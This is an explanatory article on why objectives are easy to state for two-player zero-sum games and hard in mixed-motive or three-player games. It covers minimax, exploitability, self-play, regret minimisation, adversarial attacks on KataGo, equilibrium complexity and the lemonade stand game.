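# Specifying objectives in multi-agent settings: why the goal is easy to state in some games and hard in others

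## What does it mean to state a goal for several agents?

In a multi-agent setting, several decision-makers act in the same environment, and the result for each depends partly on what the others do. Examples include chess, poker, auctions, road traffic and teams of warehouse robots. Game theorists have studied such settings mathematically since the 1920s, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) began studying them when they started to build programs that play against, or work with, other programs and people. Whoever builds such a program has to state its goal in a form a computer can use.

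The goal of a chess program is easy to state. It should win, or draw if it can't win. The goal is harder to state for a self-driving car that has to merge into a full lane. Its passenger is in a hurry, and so are the passengers of the cars already there. Even if the designer knew exactly how much each of them minds each second of delay, she would still have to decide whether the car should get its own passenger home as fast as the other cars allow or keep the whole lane moving.

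Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, found that work on multi-agent learning pursued several different aims and often left them unstated, which made results hard to compare. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the theory, still opened their list of challenges with "non-unique learning goals" and wrote that these goals "can be vague at times". When two players have exactly opposed interests, however, the minimax theorem supplies a precise goal, and much of the puzzle is why other settings have nothing comparable.

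### Players, strategies and payoffs

Game theorists call any such situation a game, and they call the decision-makers players or agents. A strategy is a rule that specifies what a player does in every position it might face. The rule may involve chance, as in "show heads half the time". A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player, and it need not be money.

Many games unfold over time, and for these the usual model is the stochastic game, also called a Markov game. Zhang and colleagues define it by a set of agents, a set of states in which the environment can be, a set of actions for each agent, a rule for how the state changes, and one reward function per agent. At every step all agents observe the state and choose their actions at the same moment. The combination of their choices, the joint action, determines together with the current state how likely each next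 state is and what reward each agent collects. An agent's payoff is the sum of its rewards over time, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

payoff = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Reinforcement learning trains a program on such a stream of rewards by trial and error. The program shifts its strategy, called its policy, towards actions that led to high rewards. With several agents, each agent's rewards depend on the other agents' policies as well as its own, because every reward function takes the joint action as its input.

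The smallest stochastic games have one state and last one step, so a table can show them in full. We lose little by starting with them. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a comparison of game theory with reinforcement learning, Garrido-Merchán (2026) says that two agents with two actions each are enough to produce the whole multi-agent difficulty.

### Opposed, common and mixed interests

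In the tables that follow, one player chooses the row and the other the column, and each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

In a zero-sum game, the payoffs always add up to zero, so with two players, one's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows a coin. The row player wins if the coins match, and the column player wins if they differ.

| | Heads | Tails |
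|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In a common-interest game, all agents receive the same payoff in every outcome. For example, two robots that meet in a corridor pass each other if both keep to their left or both keep to their right, and collide otherwise.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Between these extremes lie mixed-motive games, in which the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma.

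| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players prefer 3 each to 1 each, but each would most like to defect while the other cooperates. A game like this, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does, is called a social dilemma.

To predict what players will do, game theorists most often look for a Nash equilibrium: a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. Write uᵢ for player i's payoff, sᵢ for its strategy and s₋ᵢ for the strategies of everybody else. The set s is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy t,

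uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(t, s₋ᵢ).

In the prisoner's dilemma, if the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better either way, and the same holds for the column player, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in which each player picks a fixed side, because the loser could always have won by turning its coin over. Its only equilibrium is for both players to pick heads or tails at random with equal odds, which gives each of them 0 on average. The corridor has one equilibrium on the left, another on the right, and a third in which both robots choose at random and collide half of the time. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that players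 may randomise. He did not prove that there is only one, or that its outcome is good for the players.

Economists have a separate, weak test of whether an outcome is good. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no other outcome is better for one agent without being worse for another. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection fails this test because mutual cooperation is better for both players. The other three outcomes pass, including the two in which one player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a zero-sum game every outcome passes, because one player can gain only if another loses, so the test can't help choose between outcomes.

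### Three meanings of "the objective"

"The objective" of a multi-agent system may refer to the payoffs, which are the numbers each agent receives. It may also refer to the criterion, the standard for judging whether a way of playing (or of learning to play) is good, given the payoffs. Or it may refer to the people whose interests the system should serve. An agent usually acts for a person or organisation, its principal, and there may be as many principals as agents.

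The prisoner's dilemma shows that fixing every payoff does not fully specify the goal, because the designer must still choose a criterion. The only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, with a total payoff of 2, while the highest total is 6, from mutual cooperation. If each agent instead maximizes the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other does, both defect, and each is guaranteed at least 1. Garrido-Merchán, who works through this comparison, points out that a designer who wants the agents "to reach equilibrium" has implicitly chosen a total of 2 over a total of 6.

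Whether defection is the wrong choice depends on whom the designer works for. If she builds only the row agent, for a client who cares only about the row payoff, and the game is played once, defection serves the client better whatever the column agent does. If she builds both agents for one company that owns both payoffs, defection wastes 4 points, even though the payoff table is the same. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a difference between the individual perspective, where the aim is to achieve one participant's goals, and the planner perspective, where the aim is some notion of welfare for the whole population. It also separates two easily confused kinds of problem. Between a person and her own machine, her preferences have priority and the problem is getting the machine to follow them, while among several principals whose preferences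 all count, nobody has that priority.

Some people whose interests should count may not be players. Suppose the two agents in the prisoner's dilemma set prices for rival shops, and "cooperate" means keeping prices high. The cell with 3, 3 is then the best one for the shops taken together, but customers pay more, and the table doesn't include their payoffs. Choosing the criterion more carefully can't fix that omission.

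Recent technical work does separate payoffs from the criterion. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) divides the design of a multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) system into eight parts, with rewards and evaluation criteria as separate parts. In this account, the reward functions shape the behaviour that emerges, and the designer must still choose how to judge whether that behaviour is good. Similarly, the textbook *Multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines a learning problem, according to a review published by DLINE, as a model of the game plus a solution concept, which is game theory's term for a rule that picks out some ways of playing as solutions. Neither scheme includes the principals, so an engineer can complete every part of both without saying whom the system is for.

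### Why one agent needs only the payoffs

These distinctions don't matter when there is only one agent. Reinforcement learning rests on what Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the field's standard textbook, call the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward. If that is right, maximising this total is the only criterion needed. Garrido-Merchán proves the matching result in game theory. In a game with one player, the Nash equilibria are exactly the strategies that maximise that player's payoff, and a Pareto-efficient outcome is also one that maximises it. The two criteria therefore select the same outcomes, although they select different ones in the prisoner's dilemma.

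Whoever writes a reward function decides, well or badly, whose interests it serves. Writing a good one can be very hard, and a poor one can produce behaviour that nobody intended. Once the reward is fixed, however, it fully determines what counts as doing well.

"Maximise the expected total" assumes that the agent can work out what to expect. Garrido-Merchán gives a case in which it cannot. An agent chooses between two actions, and success is worth 10 and failure 0. One action succeeds with a probability of exactly 0.7, while the other's probability of success is known only to lie between 0.6 and 0.9. An agent that takes the midpoint, 0.75, expects 7.5 from the uncertain action and 7 from the other, so it picks the uncertain one. An agent that assumes the worst expects only 6 from the uncertain action, so it picks the other. Even a lone agent can therefore need a criterion beyond its reward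 when it cannot assign odds to what its environment will do. Other agents are a very common cause of this uncertainty.

Bowling, Jensen and Veloso (2002), in *A Formalization of Equilibria for Multiagent Planning*, illustrate this with a tiny game of football. Two agents, A and B, stand on a field of four squares, two by two, with a goal square at the western end of each row. A has the ball and starts in the north-east square; B stands directly in front of it. Both choose a move at the same time, but chance decides whose move happens first. If A runs into B, it loses the ball and has failed. A's goal is to enter either goal square, and neither the goal nor the rules ever change. What changes is B:

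- If B moves at random, A should wait until B has wandered into the south-east square, out of the way, and then go west twice. This succeeds sooner or later, with no limit on how long it takes.
- If B is a teammate with the same goal, A should stand still while B steps south, and then walk in. This takes three steps.
- If B is an opponent bent on stopping A, waiting may last for ever. A's best hope is to dodge unpredictably, make a dash once the way looks clear, and accept that it may still lose the ball.
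- If B wants A to score, but only in the southern goal square, A should go south and then west. Should A instead wait for B to step aside, as it would with a teammate, both agents would stand still indefinitely.

A plan that works in one of these cases can fail completely in another, so "reach the goal" is a full specification only when A can take B's behaviour as given.

We can check for this dependence by fixing each of the other player's possible choices in turn and finding the best action against it. In the corridor, the best action is left if the other robot goes left and right if it goes right, so an instruction to maximise one's payoff is incomplete without a forecast of what the other robot will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always best, so the instruction is clear, but it still fails because two agents that both follow it get 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

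### The three-plan game

A more serious problem than either of these arises when agents need to agree but rank the possible agreements differently. For example, two agents might each have to choose one of three plans, X, Y or Z, without seeing the other's choice. Both earn something if they choose the same plan and nothing otherwise.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Y | 0, 0 | 7, 4 | 0, 0 |
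| Z | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

The row agent does best if they meet on X, the column agent if they meet on Z, and Y is second best for both. Both designers know every number in the table. What should they tell their agents to do?

Under the goal "go for your highest payoff", the row agent chooses X, the column agent chooses Z, and both earn 0. The goal "play a Nash equilibrium" leaves seven possibilities. Each of the three matches is an equilibrium, because an agent that switches plans on its own drops to 0, and in four more equilibria the agents randomise. In the one that mixes all three plans, the agents fail to match about 70 per cent of the time and earn on average roughly 2.3 and 1.1, less than either would get from its least favourite match. Garrido-Merchán finds the same pattern in a smaller, related game, the battle of the sexes, where two people want to spend the evening together but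 one prefers the opera and the other the football. An equilibrium there can be worth 2 to a player or only 0.67, so knowing that a learning program has "converged to a Nash equilibrium" is little help in judging how well it performs.

Pareto efficiency rules out every mismatch, but it does not choose among X, Y and Z, because any move between them helps one agent and hurts the other. Moving from X to Y gives the column agent 2 more and the row agent 3 less, and moving from Y to Z gives the column agent 1 more and the row agent 2 less. Letting the agents talk beforehand would not be enough either. They would quickly agree to match, but they would still have to agree on where. The row agent's designer could tell it to hold out for X, in the hope that the column agent will take 2 over nothing, but the column agent's designer can reason the same way about Z.

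## Why is the goal easy to state when two players have opposed interests?

In the three-plan game, neither designer could instruct her agent without guessing which plan the other agent would settle on. A designer doesn't have to guess when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that each player in such a game has a highest average payoff it can guarantee whatever the opponent does, and that the opponent can keep it from averaging more. The designer can therefore tell her agent to secure that payoff, whoever the opponent is.

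### One game solved in full

The table below shows only the row player's payoffs, because the column player's are the same numbers with the sign reversed.

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 3 | −1 |
| Second row | −2 | 1 |

Suppose the row player chooses first, and the column player sees her choice before making his own. He answers the first row with the second column, which gives her −1, and the second row with the first column, which gives her −2. The most she can guarantee with a fixed choice is therefore −1. If he has to choose first, he can hold her to 1 by picking the second column. Any payoff from −1 to 1 seems possible, depending on which player better predicts the other's choice.

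Randomising closes this gap. Let the row player choose the first row with probability p. Her expected payoff is

- 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 against the first column,
- −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p against the second column.

One of these rises with p and the other falls, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal. This happens at p = 3/7, where both are 1/7. The result holds even if the column player knows that she uses 3/7, as long as he can't predict the individual draw.

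He can do the same calculation from his side. If he chooses the first column with probability q, she expects 4q − 1 from the first row and 1 − 3q from the second. He wants to make the larger of these as small as possible, which happens at q = 2/7, where both are again 1/7. She can therefore guarantee herself an average of at least 1/7, and he can keep her average from going any higher.

By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the two calculations meet in this way in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Write u(x, y) for the row player's expected payoff when she uses the strategy x and he uses y, where both strategies may involve chance. Then

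max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = v.

On the left side, the row player commits first and the column player replies as harmfully as he can, whereas on the right side the column player commits first. The left side can't exceed the right, because choosing second never hurts a player. Von Neumann showed that the two sides are equal once players may randomise. Game theorists call v the value of the game, and they call a strategy that secures it a minimax strategy.

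Now suppose the row player simply tosses a coin between the rows. She expects 1/2 against the first column but 0 against the second, so an opponent who notices will stay with the second column. Her coin guarantees only 0, which is 1/7 less than she could have had. This shortfall is the strategy's exploitability:

exploitability of x = v − min over y of u(x, y).

The exploitability of a column strategy y is the maximum of u(x, y) over x, minus v. A minimax strategy has an exploitability of 0, and every other strategy has a higher one. For example, always choosing the first row has an exploitability of 8/7. Exploitability therefore measures how far a player falls short of the goal.

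### Why "play the minimax strategy" is a complete goal

A two-player zero-sum game may have many equilibria, but all of them give the row player the same payoff, v. So if we know that a program has reached an equilibrium, we also know how well it does against an opponent that plays equally well. In the battle of the sexes, by contrast, different equilibria give the same player different payoffs.

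The minimax strategy also guarantees the player at least v against any opponent, including one who has read the program's code. Every game offers some guarantee, but in the prisoner's dilemma both players can do better than theirs. In a zero-sum game, a competent opponent can hold the player to v, so the player can't aim for more against that opponent. Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain in *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* that a player who uses an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average if the rules favour neither side or the players take turns on each side. In the game above, the row player gains 1/7 per round and loses the same amount per round after the players swap seats.

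Two designers who have never spoken may compute different equilibria of the same game. In the corridor game this can make the robots collide. In a two-player zero-sum game it does no harm, because the strategies are interchangeable. To see why, take two equilibria, (x, y) and (x′, y′). Since x is a best reply to y, and y′ is the most harmful reply to x′,

u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′).

The same argument with the two equilibria exchanged gives

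u(x′, y′) ≥ u(x, y′) ≥ u(x, y).

Each chain starts where the other ends, so all four payoffs are equal. This means x′ earns as much against y as x does, which is the most any strategy can earn against y. Likewise, y concedes as little against x′ as y′ does, which is the least any strategy can concede against x′. So x′ and y form an equilibrium, even though they came from different ones. The value is also unique, because any two equilibria have the same payoff.

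Finally, a computer can find the strategy efficiently. Let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities of the two rows. The row player's problem is to make v as large as possible subject to

- 3x₁ − 2x₂ ≥ v,
- −x₁ + x₂ ≥ v,
- x₁ + x₂ = 1, with neither probability below 0.

The two upper lines require a payoff of at least v against each column. Mixtures of columns need no extra lines, because they only average these payoffs. Every expression is a sum of unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers, so this is a linear programme, which standard methods can solve in a time that grows polynomially with the size of the table. The column player's problem is the mirror image of this one, called its dual, and the two have the same solution value.

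The table for chess, Go or full-scale poker would be too large to write down. Go alone has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. The minimax strategy still exists in these games and is the right target for anyone who wants the guarantee, but programs have to approach it by learning.

### Why self-play suits this goal

A program that trains against copies of itself always has an opponent that benefits from finding its weaknesses. Interchangeability also means that if training ends at an equilibrium, the program is not at a disadvantage when it first meets an opponent that trained elsewhere.

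One way to turn this into an algorithm is to change the standard method for a single agent. That method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of how much total reward each action in each state will lead to. After every step it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. Taking the best action makes sense only if nobody is working against the agent. Michael Littman's minimax-Q (1994) therefore keeps an estimate Q(s, a, o) for each state s, own action a and opponent's action o, and updates it by

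Q(s, a, o) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, o) + α [r + γV(s′)],

where r is the reward, γ the discount factor, α a small step size and V(s′) the minimax value of the table of estimates in the next state, s′. If that table happened to be the one we solved above, V(s′) would be 1/7. The opponent's habits affect which entries the algorithm updates most often, but they don't enter V. As long as every combination of actions keeps coming up and α shrinks at a suitable rate, the estimates converge to the true minimax values. Shoham and colleagues observed that extensions of Q-learning had done well in zero-sum games and in games with a common payoff, and less well in stochastic games with other mixtures of interests.

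Another route goes through regret. A player's regret after many rounds is the difference between what it would have earned with the best single strategy, chosen in hindsight, and what it did earn. Suppose the row player's regret per round is at most ε and the column player's at most δ. Write x̄ and ȳ for their average strategies over all rounds, and ū for the average payoff that the row player received. Then

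max over x of u(x, ȳ) ≤ ū + ε, and min over y of u(x̄, y) ≥ ū − δ.

If we subtract the second line from the first, ū drops out:

max over x of u(x, ȳ) − min over y of u(x̄, y) ≤ ε + δ.

The left side is the exploitability of x̄ plus the exploitability of ȳ. So when two learners each drive their own regret per round towards zero, their average strategies approach minimax play, even though neither was aiming at an equilibrium. This step depends on opposed interests, since ū cancels only because it is both her gain and his loss. The result also covers only the average strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, the learners may keep cycling through the three moves while their average strategies settle at one third on each move.

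Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) applies this idea to games such as poker, where players make many decisions without seeing all the cards. Brown and Sandholm describe a version that starts from random play. The program simulates a hand against itself, then calculates how much more or less one player would have earned by choosing each other action at each decision. This is possible because the program has access to every player's strategy in self-play. It adds these differences to running totals and then favours the actions with the highest totals. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of all the strategies it has used converges to a Nash equilibrium. According to Brown and Sandholm, every competitive program for Texas hold'em in at least the six years before their article had used some form of CFR. Their own program, Pluribus, used it in six-player poker, where CFR is not guaranteed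 to converge to a Nash equilibrium.

### A guarantee is not a prize

A minimax strategy protects its user from losing on average, but it may win very little. In rock-paper-scissors, it chooses each throw one third of the time, which earns exactly 0 on average against everyone, including a player who always throws rock. Shoham and colleagues illustrated the point with the game's world championship, whose winners, they wrote, "are never equilibrium players". Andrew Bergel, who won the 2005 event in Toronto, said that he read his competitors' minds.

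This is weaker evidence than it looks. A player who randomises evenly has an even chance in each match. If the event was a straight knockout, the champion had to win about nine matches in a row, and the chance of that is 1 in 512. Even if several people had randomised every time, we would expect no such champion in a handful of years. But the reasoning behind the anecdote is sound. Someone who predicts opponents well enough to win 60 per cent of her matches has a chance of about 1 in 100, five times better, and nobody can get that advantage from the equilibrium strategy. Shoham and colleagues admitted that the example was partly humorous. They expected two players who repeated the game for long enough to drift towards equilibrium, especially if both were computer programs.

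Rock-paper-scissors is also an extreme case, because no throw is a mistake against an opponent who randomises evenly. In most games, players can make mistakes. Suppose the game we solved had a third column that gave the row player 2 in either row. Her minimax strategy would stay the same, and she would gain 2 every time her opponent mistakenly chose that column. This is how a program designed only to avoid losing can still win a lot of money from weak poker players.

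To win as much as possible, a player has to study its opponents and depart from minimax play. Brown and Sandholm warn that a player who switches to paper against a habitual rock-thrower becomes exploitable, since the opponent can change at any moment. They add that the methods then available for exploiting opponents needed too much data to compete with humans outside small games. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) presents a poker program that can use the history of earlier hands to exploit its opponents. The program trains against three pools of opponents: a league of rated rivals, a set of hand-written weak players modelled on common human types, and past versions of itself. A different choice of pools would reward different play. Winning the most therefore requires a forecast of other players' behaviour, which the minimax goal does not, and even in a zero-sum game a designer has to choose between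 the two goals.

### Beating champions does not show minimax play

When nobody can calculate a program's exploitability, people usually judge it by which opponents it beats. This can hide a weakness, as the small game shows. Every row strategy scores exactly 1/7 against a column player who uses the minimax probabilities, so a row player who always picks the first row does as well against him as a perfect player would. Her exploitability is 8/7, but only an opponent who tries to exploit her will reveal it.

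In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) built such an opponent for KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a search explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program, the attacker, solely to beat it. The attacker could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, and it trained against early, weak versions of KataGo before later ones.

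Their first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to end the game too early. Adding a simple rule prevented this. They then trained another attacker against the patched program, and it exploited a more serious weakness. KataGo misjudges large groups of stones that close into a ring, and loses them. This attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which the researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than any human. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits. Training this attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

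The attacker is a poor Go player. Amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, so who wins depends on the pairing, as in rock-paper-scissors. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players alternate colours, the value of the game is 0. An opponent who wins 97.3 per cent of the time then averages about 0.95 per game, out of a possible 1. This figure is a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, because a better attacker might exist.

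Exploitability is defined as what a best-responding opponent could gain, so a weakness counts even if exploiting it requires looking inside KataGo's network, which no ordinary opponent can do. This weakness turned out not to require such access. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the attacker's game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server.

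The convergence result for regret does not rule out such a weakness in KataGo. The result covers the average of all the strategies in training and requires low regret over every alternative strategy, but KataGo plays with a recent network, which has to generalise from the positions it has met. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, the program's creator explains that ring-shaped groups are very rare in the training games, so the network applies rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups. Nothing would lead a copy of KataGo with the same blind spot to steer the game towards such a group, so neither side would learn to punish the mistake.

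### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions with ring-shaped groups. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved program, the attacker won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then examined three defences. The first was KataGo's own, after more than twice as much of the special training as before. For the second, they ran nine rounds, each time training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training a new attacker against the result. For the third, they trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. KataGo's convolutional network processes the board mainly in small neighbourhoods,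 which might explain why it misreads a ring that spans half the board. The table gives the results of attackers trained or retrained against each version. The second figure for December 2023 comes from *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account of the same research.

| Version under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 network, ring positions added | 4,096 | 47% |
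| December 2023 network, ring positions added | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 network, ring positions added | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 network, ring positions added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Network after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, and the transformer was a weaker player than KataGo at the same search budget, so the rows are not a clean ranking of the defences. Every defence worked well against the attacks it had trained on, but this success did not generalise to new ones, most of which were variants of the ring that a human would find no harder to handle. Tseng and colleagues also found another kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but did worse than the ring attacks when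 KataGo searched more.

The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits against the network that had been through nine rounds, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that, after much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo would take too much computing power to be practical. In the nine-round experiment, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them, so training against many attacks would take a great deal of computing power.

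Both groups suggested that training against a varied population of opponents might do better than plain self-play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of this idea in another two-player setting. Two population methods, League and PSRO, produced strategies that were mostly harder to exploit than one trained without an opponent. But a newly trained exploiter learned to beat all of them more than half the time, so none had reached an exact equilibrium.

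In all of these studies, the researchers knew the goal, which was minimax play. They could therefore say that KataGo had failed and put a lower bound on how badly. The hard part was reaching the goal and checking whether a program had reached it.

A program's results in normal play seem to be a poor guide to its exploitability. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, but he had a two-stone head start in each game, worth about 18 points (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Before the match, he said that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). The researcher who had learned the ring attack, by contrast, once beat an older version of KataGo after giving it nine stones.

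In the undated interview with Go Magic, Wu said that added training positions had corrected the vast majority of KataGo's known misjudgements, but that the underlying research problem was "still unsolved". Since those studies, KataGo's training site has announced support for transformer networks, in July 2026, and the developers began using them for self-play in August. The site describes them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models, but its ratings come from games among KataGo's own networks, which can't reveal a weakness that all of them share. Testing whether the new networks handle rings better would require newly trained attackers. One such attacker won 78 per cent of its games against the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built.

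## What changes with a third player or partly shared interests?

KataGo's developers knew that the goal was minimax play, though they could not reach it. The designers in the three-plan game can compute every equilibrium, guarantee and best reply, but they still don't know what goal to give their agents.

### The three-plan game without a minimax theorem

In that game, a match on plan X gives the row agent 10 and the column agent 2, a match on Y gives them 7 and 4, a match on Z gives them 5 each, and a mismatch gives them nothing. An agent will randomise between plans only if they give it the same expected payoff, and this condition determines the probabilities. Suppose both agents use only X and Y. The column agent is indifferent between them when the row agent chooses X with probability 2/3, since 2 × 2/3 = 4 × 1/3. The row agent is indifferent when the column agent chooses X with probability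 7/17. Repeating this calculation for the other combinations of plans gives the remaining equilibria.

| Plans in use | Row agent's payoff | Column agent's payoff | How often they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | always |
| Y | 7 | 4 | always |
| Z | 5 | 5 | always |
| X and Y | 4.12 | 1.33 | 47% |
| X and Z | 3.33 | 1.43 | 43% |
| Y and Z | 2.92 | 2.22 | 49% |
| X, Y and Z | 2.26 | 1.05 | 30% |

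The row agent's payoff ranges from 2.26 to 10 across the seven equilibria, whereas in a two-player zero-sum game it would be the same in all of them. This game therefore has no single value for a designer to aim for. The equilibrium strategies aren't interchangeable either. If one designer correctly computes the equilibrium on X and the other correctly computes the one on Z, their agents earn 0.

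Each agent does have a security level, the highest average payoff it can guarantee itself. The row agent can guarantee itself 70/31, or about 2.26, by choosing X, Y and Z with probabilities 7/31, 10/31 and 14/31. The column agent can guarantee itself 20/19, or about 1.05. In a two-player zero-sum game, the two guarantees add up to the total payoff. Here they add up to about 3.3, while every match gives the two agents a combined payoff of at least 10, so they can get most of the payoff only by cooperating.

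Playing safe isn't stable either. If the column agent plays its safe mixture, the row agent can raise its payoff to 5.26 by always choosing X. If the row agent plays its safe mixture, the column agent does best by choosing Z. If both switch at once, they earn nothing.

An equilibrium strategy also no longer protects the agent that uses it. In the equilibrium that mixes all three plans, the row agent's probabilities are 10/19, 5/19 and 4/19, because these values make the column agent indifferent among its plans. If the column agent always chooses Z, the row agent earns only 1.05 on average with this mix, less than half of what it could have guaranteed itself.

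Self-play also loses its justification. Suppose two agents alternate between both choosing X and both choosing Z. The row agent averages 7.5 and the column agent 3.5. Neither has any regret, since the row agent would have averaged 5 by always choosing X, and the column agent 2.5 by always choosing Z. In a zero-sum game, their average strategies would therefore be close to an equilibrium. Here, each agent's average strategy is to choose X or Z with equal probability. Two agents that draw independently from these strategies choose different actions in half of the rounds and average only 3.75 and 1.75. The row agent could do better by always choosing X, so these strategies are not an equilibrium.

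*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains that low regret still yields a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint choices from which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. The rhythm of X and Z is one example. Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, so the weaker concept leaves a designer with more candidates to choose from.

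### Why computing an equilibrium can take too long

A matching game like this with three plans has seven equilibria, and one with 20 plans has more than a million. A designer might settle for finding any one of them, which is trivial in matching games but hard in general. In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2005) proved that the problem is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players. Other researchers soon extended the result to three players and then to two.

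PPAD is the class of problems that amount to finding a dead end in a building with an enormous number of rooms joined by one-way corridors. Each room has at most one way in and one way out, and you start in a room that has only a way out. If you keep walking, you must eventually reach a room with no exit, because the number of rooms is finite and returning to a room you have visited would require an extra way in. But you might have to walk through billions of rooms to get there. Nash's theorem likewise guarantees that an equilibrium exists without giving a quick way to find it. "Complete" means that a fast method for finding equilibria would also solve every other problem in the class quickly. Nobody knows such a method, though nobody has proved that there is none.

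The result concerns the worst case, so many particular games may be easy. Still, a linear programme can solve any two-player zero-sum game, and Brown and Sandholm point out that this guarantee is lost with three players. Any two-player game can be made into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a dummy player who has only one action and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two. The dummy has nothing to decide, so the equilibria are exactly those of the original game. A fast method for three-player zero-sum games would therefore solve every two-player game too.

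Adding a dummy player also makes the three-plan game zero-sum, but the two designers still face the same problem. The dummy loses 12 if the agents meet on X, 11 if they meet on Y, 10 if they meet on Z, and nothing if they choose different plans.

### Three sellers on a beach

The difficulty also arises without an artificial dummy player, when all three players make real choices. *The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) describes a game in which three sellers share a round island with twelve spots, numbered like a clock. Every night all three choose a spot at the same time, without talking. Customers go to the nearest stand, so a seller alone on a spot earns the sum of the distances to the next stand clockwise and anticlockwise. Two sellers on the same spot earn 6 each and leave 12 for the third. If all three choose the same spot, they earn 8 each. The total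 is always 24, so subtracting 8 from every payoff makes the game zero-sum.

Stands at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock form an equilibrium in which everyone earns 8. Every rotation of that pattern is also an equilibrium, whatever order the sellers are in. Suppose Alice computes the equilibrium that puts her at 12, Bob computes the one that puts him at 1 (with the others at 5 and 9), and Candy computes the one that puts her at 11 (with the others at 3 and 7). None of them has made an error, but the stands end up side by side at 11, 12 and 1, so Alice, in the middle, earns 2 and the others earn 11 each.

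A seller who picks a spot at random earns at least 6 points on average, wherever the others stand. Nobody can guarantee more, because two sellers on opposite sides of the island hold the third to 6. The three guarantees add up to 18 of the 24 points, and the other 6 go to whichever two sellers manage to cooperate. *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* (2012) points out that two sellers who stand opposite each other share 18 points, so they average 9 each instead of the 8 they would get from an equal three-way split. The paper's program, TeamUP, tries to establish such a partnership.

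Zinkevich and colleagues ran competitions in 2009 and 2010, each with nine teams and 100 rounds per game. In an earlier trial, a program that never moved had beaten various sophisticated ones, presumably because it was easy to cooperate with. Two programs stood opposite each other in 67.6 per cent of rounds in the first competition and 96.7 per cent in the second. Random moves would have produced this in 22.9 per cent of rounds. So programs by different designers can settle on an equilibrium without communicating, at least when they play many rounds.

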